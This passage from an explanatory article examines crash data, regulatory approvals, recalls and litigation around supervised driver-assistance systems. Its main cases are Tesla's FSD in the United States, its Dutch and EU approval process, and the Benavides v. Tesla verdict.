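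Suppose, with invented numbers, that the customers of two companies drive the same total distance, and each group has 200 reportable crashes. If one company learns of 95% of its crashes and the other learns of 20%, the first will file 190 reports and the second 40. The company with the better data will look nearly five times as dangerous. The NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably not comprehensive.

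Tesla's reporting also has gaps. NHTSA has opened an audit into why some of the company's reports came late and whether any are missing. The senators say that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell what happened. Electrek has had to match the redacted reports with local news coverage of fatal crashes.

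Tesla's two sets of figures can't be used to check each other either. The dossier lists 382 major collisions with FSD in the first ten months of 2025, while the federal count has 1,043 reports for the full year. The federal count also includes crashes involving Autopilot or older hardware, crashes within the longer 30-second window, and crashes that caused injuries without an airbag deployment.

NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, and the reports are useful for that purpose. For example, they helped prompt the agency's investigation of FSD running red lights. A single alarming report can justify a closer look even if nobody knows how many miles were driven without a similar incident.

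### The crash in Katy, Texas

A report under the order also doesn't establish that the automation caused the crash. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight past the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

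According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Because the feature was on shortly before a death, the crash would qualify as a Level 2 crash in the federal data. In the formula it probably belongs in *d*, with the crashes not caused by an automation mistake.

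The NTSB's findings on the crash of a Tesla into a Texas home are preliminary, and it is still determining the probable cause, although The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that it had found the driver, and not FSD, to be the cause. The driver told police about passing out. The accelerator was fully pressed, but that doesn't show whether the driver was conscious. Investigators also found searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" on the driver's phone. If the driver did pass out, investigators could reasonably examine how the car responded to an unconscious person holding down the pedal, even if FSD's own driving was faultless.

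A few such cases could change the rate substantially when the totals are small. Tesla's dossier attributes only 49 major collisions to FSD on local roads in ten months, so reclassifying ten of them would lower the rate by about a fifth.

### A trial that could settle it

The cleanest test would be a randomized trial. A carmaker could take owners who don't have its supervised feature, give it free to a randomly chosen half, and count every serious crash in both groups for at least a year, whether or not the feature was on. Random assignment would make the groups similar in their roads, weather and habits. The 5-second and 30-second rules would no longer matter, and the count would include crashes in manual driving caused by skills lost or phone habits formed while using the feature.

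The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. People driving Teslas by hand with active safety have about 0.51 major collisions per million miles. If owners given FSD used it for 40% of their miles, and it halved collisions while on, as Tesla's adjusted figures suggest, their overall rate would fall by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, each group would need to drive about 700 million miles, which is roughly what 50,000 cars drive in a year. Both groups together would drive fewer miles than manually driven Teslas in North America do in three weeks. Detecting the same reduction in deaths would take around 50 times as much driving, so the trial would have to rely on airbag crashes.

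The study would have to last long enough for owners to get used to the feature, since new users behaved better than experienced ones in several of the road studies. An outside team should collect the crashes from police and insurance records, to include any the car failed to transmit. It should also count crashes per car as well as per mile, in case people drive more with the feature. A result for FSD would be weak evidence about BlueCruise or Super Cruise, which work on different roads and monitor their drivers differently.

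Tesla already withholds FSD from owners who don't pay for it, so a free trial would take nothing away from anyone. This answers the objection a company could raise that it shouldn't withhold a feature it believes saves lives. Regulators may instead worry that giving the feature to 50,000 new drivers exposes other road users to a risk nobody has measured. But companies routinely do this with software updates, without a comparison group.

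Without a randomized trial, the best substitute would be for independent researchers with access to the cars' data to compare the same driver on the same stretch of road, at the same time of day and in similar weather, with the feature on and off. Cicchino has called for studies of this kind, based on owners' vehicle data. They would remove most of the selection bias remaining in Tesla's figures, but not the part that comes from a driver's reasons for switching the feature on that particular day. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven, road type and operating conditions along with their crashes, which would let outsiders make a rougher comparison for every carmaker. In May 2026 NHTSA said it would keep the reporting order in its current form for now.

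## How authorities approve, restrict and recall these features

Regulators have had to decide about supervised features without a randomized trial. In the United States, a carmaker can release a feature without prior approval, and the authorities step in if it proves defective. In Europe, an authority has to approve the feature first. European regulators therefore have to predict how well customers will supervise a car, which American regulators can learn from crashes.

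### Recalls and investigations in the United States

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers Level 2 automation. NHTSA did not have to test BlueCruise or FSD before customers used them. The agency can investigate a suspected defect, first in a preliminary evaluation and then in a more thorough engineering analysis. If it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order a recall.

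NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at crash scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. According to the recall notice, the defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. NHTSA was treating inadequate safeguards against foreseeable inattention as a flaw in the product, even though the manual told drivers to pay attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars to resolve the investigation.

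The remedy was an over-the-air software update from Tesla. It made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the automated steering off the highway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. It did not limit the steering to the highways Tesla intended it for.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the first investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The IIHS study of borrowed Teslas gives another reason for doubt, since its drivers learned within a month to satisfy the reminders without paying more attention. Those cars had software from before the recall, though, so the study doesn't show how drivers responded to the update.

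The update arrived 28 months after the investigation began, and customers used Autopilot throughout. In its report on the first investigation, NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. It did not estimate how many of these a faster remedy would have prevented, or how many crashes Autopilot prevented in the meantime.

The agency is currently investigating FSD. In October 2024 it began to examine crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. By March 2026 it had upgraded this to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles that might have the defect, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). The evidence so far is the nine crashes described earlier. A separate investigation into red lights and wrong-way driving covers nearly 3 million vehicles.

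The visibility case should be easier to remedy than the Autopilot one. The 2023 recall tried to lower *m*, the share of the car's mistakes that drivers miss, by changing how drivers behave. In the visibility case, the suspected defect is that the car doesn't recognize in time that its cameras are impaired. Better detection would help even if drivers became no more attentive, as long as the car then slowed down or gave an early warning.

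### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. After the two BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA on April 14 with three new recommendations. NHTSA should require new cars with Level 2 automation to have:

- a data connection that tells the manufacturer about any crash it has to report to the government
- a recorder that logs whether the automation was available and on, what alerts it gave, and any faults in it or in related systems such as emergency braking
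- a driver monitor with the improvements that the NTSB also wants from Ford, such as counting repeated short looks away

The NTSB also repeated an older request that all new vehicles have technology that can prevent or limit driving when it detects a drunk driver. Such technology might have helped more in the Philadelphia crash than any change to BlueCruise. In a separate letter, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 design.

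The NTSB wanted answers within 90 days, by mid-July 2026. In the same letters, it closed three recommendations from 2017 as "unacceptable action", its label for an inadequate response. In one of them, it had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles that customers drive with the automation on, which are needed to compare companies' crash counts. The new recommendations would improve the data on each crash, but none of them covers mileage.

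### What UN Regulation 171 allows

In Europe, a car needs type approval before anyone can sell it. One country's authority tests the design against common rules, and an approval under those rules is valid throughout the EU. The main rules for Level 2 features are in UN Regulation 171, which a UN body adopted in March 2024.

The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. According to Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024), when a driver lets go, the car has to give a reminder after about five seconds, and add a sound or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver keeps relying on the feature too much, the car can refuse to switch it on for later trips. Manufacturers have to collect data on their systems and report to the approval authority once a year.

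Later amendments to the regulation allow hands-free driving on motorways. Since September 26, 2025, the regulation has also allowed system-initiated maneuvers there, according to Phonandroid's *La conduite autonome de Tesla (FSD) enfin autorisée en Europe ?* (2025). These are lane changes and similar moves that the car starts without the driver requesting or confirming them. Further amendments will apply in the EU from January 2027.

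FSD does not fit these rules, partly because of how it works. Ramon Gouweleeuw and Harm Jan Mostert of RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explain why in a June 2026 presentation, *ADAS L2 developments*. A conventional system has separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, and an authority can set limits for each. FSD is an end-to-end system, one large model that turns sensor data into driving commands. Holding such a model to a specific numerical limit can be impractical, and a test may not give the same result twice.

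Under Article 39 of the EU vehicle approval regulation, a manufacturer can get an exemption for technology that is incompatible with the rules. It must explain the incompatibility, show at least an equivalent level of safety, and supply test results to prove it. Safety is compared with the requirements from which the manufacturer wants to be exempt, so FSD had to be at least as safe as a system that meets them, but not necessarily safer than a person driving unaided.

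Tesla asked for five exemptions, and its dossier offers evidence for each.

| What Tesla wanted the car to be allowed to do | Some of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| On highways, start its own maneuvers without asking for hands on the wheel, if the cabin camera can see the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than with manual driving |
| The same on all other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
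| Start maneuvers even when its monitor has flagged the driver as inattentive | Warnings came shortly before only 2.5% of lane changes |
| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55% to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than with manual driving |
| Exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the traffic | In 98% of high-speed cases in a European sample, the car was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic |

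The lane-change reductions are much larger than the 48% to 59% that Tesla reports for minor collisions in general. Drivers sometimes change lanes by hand to avoid a crash, which might explain part of the gap.

End-to-end design justifies some of these requests better than others. It is hard to guarantee that a neural network will never exceed a cornering limit, but separate software can tell the driver to hold the wheel, whatever steers the car. Here Tesla argues that some rules limit comfort and usability so much that drivers won't adopt a system that would make them safer. That may be true, but it depends on the system's safety benefit and has little to do with whether the technology is compatible with the rules.

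Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each involving one road feature, such as a crosswalk or traffic light. It reports no safety-critical events and an overall pass rate above 99%. The rate at roundabouts was 98.9%, so about 77 of 6,974 tests failed. At that rate, a driver who crosses one roundabout a day would experience a failure about every three months.

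### The Dutch approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands on April 10, 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it spent more than 18 months on the assessment, including over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics. It will not publish everything, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

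The assessment included data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) of driving in Europe with the system on, which RDW compared with data from recent Teslas without it. That distance is too short to show by itself whether cars with the system were as safe, so RDW had to rely heavily on its own test runs and its review of the system's design.

RDW's public claims about the system became more modest. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it was saying that the system was "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test.

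By then nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents". Over that distance, ordinary owners driving by hand would have had around 18 collisions by Tesla's definitions. If the system had halved that rate, there would still have been about nine. Zero collisions would be extraordinary, so by "relevant incidents" RDW probably means something narrower. For example, it might leave out crashes that it doesn't blame on the system. RDW has not explained the term, and without the underlying count, outsiders can't use the statement to judge the system's safety.

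RDW continues to supervise the system after approving it. Tesla must report on it monthly instead of yearly, and RDW can investigate or impose measures. TechCentral.ie notes that in Europe an authority also tests each update before release and can refuse it. In the United States, Tesla can send customers a new version without prior approval.

### Which countries followed, and what worried them

Other EU countries can recognize a provisional approval before the EU decides. Eleven had done so by late November: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy, the last to do so, still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to SicurAUTO.it, while the Netherlands allows the same car to be driven hands-free.

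While it was still deciding, Finland's transport agency reported that the system often makes safer decisions than a person and reacts faster, and it saw significant potential for the system to reduce accidents (Traficom, 2026). But it also described the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk. These points are in tension because, if the car can make a sudden mistake faster than a person can react, the driver has to anticipate it.

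Traficom was particularly concerned about hands-free driving on slippery roads. To correct the car, a driver must get both hands on a wheel that may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. On Volvo's test track, holding the wheel did not prevent crashes into an object ahead, but drivers there had several seconds to react and hesitated. The time it takes to reach the wheel should matter much more in a sudden skid.

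The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) opposes the approval more broadly. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, it asked governments not to recognize the approval until there was meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads and someone other than Tesla had publicly answered ETSC's questions. It wants drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in every supervised car. It also argues that Article 39 is the wrong procedure for a decision of this size, because RDW's test results are not public and the EU committee meets in private.

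Ford's BlueCruise also has an Article 39 approval, but only for certain motorways. Tesla's system works on many more types of road. By September 1, more than 70,000 drivers were using it in the first five countries to allow it. ETSC points to Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro as an alternative, since Mercedes designed it to meet the 2027 version of Regulation 171 without an exemption.

ETSC also asks who will notice safety problems after approval. It reports that when a Swiss official asked whether RDW would analyze crashes in countries that adopt its approval, RDW said it would contact the authorities there and discuss the situation. ETSC wants Europe to require public crash reports like those that NHTSA collects. Europe requires a test before release, unlike the United States, but keeps much of the evidence private.

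### The compromise on speeding

When RDW approved the system, drivers could set it to go up to 50% over the speed limit. Tesla justified this by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit and that driving exactly at the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Sweden's transport administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused it in July, objecting to the speeding and to how poorly the system ensured that drivers were watching at intersections and roundabouts, according to Clubic's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*.

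Germany offered its support in return for a new name and a lower maximum margin over the speed limit. On November 3 Tesla cut that margin from 50% to 10%, and the setting now resets to zero each time the car starts. In a 30 km/h zone, a driver can set the car to go at most 33 km/h, down from 45. This matters because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs 2.25 times the braking distance at 45 km/h that it needs at 30, but only about 1.2 times at 33.

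ETSC still considers the 10% margin illegal, as it did the 50% margin, because Regulation 171 forbids a setting that makes the car exceed the speed limit it has detected.

The lower margin also doesn't help when the car has the limit wrong. If the car reads the limit as 50 km/h, a 10% cap permits 55. In July the Belgian road safety organization Johanna.be tested the system in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed an incorrect limit. The test was small and predates the November changes, but repeating it would be an easy way to check them.

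Since a second update on November 16, the car warns distracted drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (81 mph). ETSC replied that Tesla had never requested an exemption for hands-free driving above that speed, and that RDW therefore should not have allowed it.

### The vote on December 15

The EU's Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles will discuss the system on December 15, 2026. According to Tesla Mag (2026), the agenda allots 30 minutes to the discussion and lists it "with possible vote", a note that was absent from the agenda for the previous meeting in October. Approval requires votes in favor from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

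On December 4 Tabarot announced that France would vote in favor. He cited road tests of two cars and changes that Tesla had made at France's request. Boursorama's *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie d'aide à la conduite* reports that France also asked for closer monitoring of the rollout. Clubic notes that nobody has said exactly what Tesla guaranteed.

| Countries voting yes | Number of states | Share of EU population |
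|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| Those and Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| Those, Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed for approval | 15 | 65% |

Even with France and Germany, Tesla would need at least one more country, and a small one would not be enough. Ireland would be the fifteenth state but has only about 1% of the EU's population. Adding Spain would be enough, but it has not said how it will vote. The votes of the 12 countries are not certain either, because recognizing the Dutch approval does not oblige a government to vote for it in Brussels, as Finland's agency has pointed out.

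Precedent favors Tesla. ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. But according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission has written that everyone involved still thinks technical changes are needed to resolve safety concerns. The committee could also postpone the vote again.

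If the committee votes no, the Netherlands has to withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it will lapse. If it votes yes, the Commission has to adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. After that, any manufacturer could use the same exemptions. Tesla had to persuade RDW that its driver monitoring was strict enough to let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and the new rules will determine whether companies with weaker monitoring can let drivers do so too.

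### China's move toward advance control

China has also tightened its control of what it calls combined driver assistance. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway, killing three people, seconds after its assistance feature warned of an obstacle and the driver took over. The following month the industry ministry told carmakers to test these features thoroughly, define their limits clearly and stop exaggerating what they can do. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard that includes driver monitoring requirements and is proposed to start in 2027. Such a standard would set the same minimum for every carmaker in advance, whereas Europe is first negotiating exceptions for one company. Tesla began sending its driving software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026, after regulatory delays, Boursorama reports.

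### Whether telling drivers to supervise is enough

Every authority described here says that the driver remains responsible. That leaves open whether the manufacturer is responsible too, which American officials and courts have begun to examine.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend its sales license for 30 days. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The state had decided that a warning does not make up for a misleading name. But its remedy changed only how Tesla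 described the features, and there is little evidence that a better name makes drivers more careful.

The larger test is Benavides v. Tesla. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

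Tesla seemed to have a strong defense. According to the court's June 2025 order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), McGee admitted that he had looked down and run a stop sign. He also admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for driving it safely. Tesla said that he had pressed the accelerator, overriding cruise control set at 45 mph, and that the car would have displayed a message that it would no longer brake by itself. Tesla added that experts on both sides agreed an attentive driver would have avoided the crash.

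The plaintiffs answered that manufacturers have a duty to guard against foreseeable carelessness. They argued that Autopilot's design made drivers less engaged, and that Tesla could have limited it to suitable roads, as General Motors did with Super Cruise. One of their experts testified that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and Angulo but did not warn McGee in time.

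Tesla called this a demand that it prevent drivers from being irresponsible. It cited SAE's guidance that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where to use the feature, though SAE's levels do not measure safety. Tesla had a stronger argument on causation. The plaintiffs' expert on complacency conceded that no specific study showed that Autopilot drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and that any claim about whether McGee would have used the phone without Autopilot was speculative. Road studies that find more distraction with automation on average can't show what one driver would have done on one evening.

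McGee also testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, according to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025). Like most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track, he expected this despite knowing the rule. The claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately also survived, partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

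In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), lawyers had argued over two main defects, that Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and the verdict suggests that the jury accepted both. NHTSA had raised similar objections in the 2023 recall. By giving most of the blame to the driver, the jury accepted that telling people to supervise matters, but not that it ends the maker's duty.

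The case was unusual because the victims were outside the Tesla. In earlier Autopilot lawsuits the person harmed had been in the car, according to the same school's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Unlike a driver who ignores a warning, Benavides and Angulo had received none, and they had never agreed to supervise the system.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that carmakers do not insure everyone against reckless drivers. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This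 limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed a brief, objecting that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The objection has some force, since no federal rule in 2019 governed which roads Tesla allowed or how it monitored drivers. But if following industry practice were always a defense, a company could escape liability for a weak safeguard as long as its competitors' were equally weak. In 2024, IIHS gave most of the driver assistance systems it tested a poor rating for their safeguards.

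The plaintiffs told the court in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled the driver, McGee, about its safety. In November Tesla repeated that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash, according to Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but an appeals court's reasoning would guide federal judges in Florida, Alabama and Georgia in later cases where a driver who was supposed to be watching the road hits someone.
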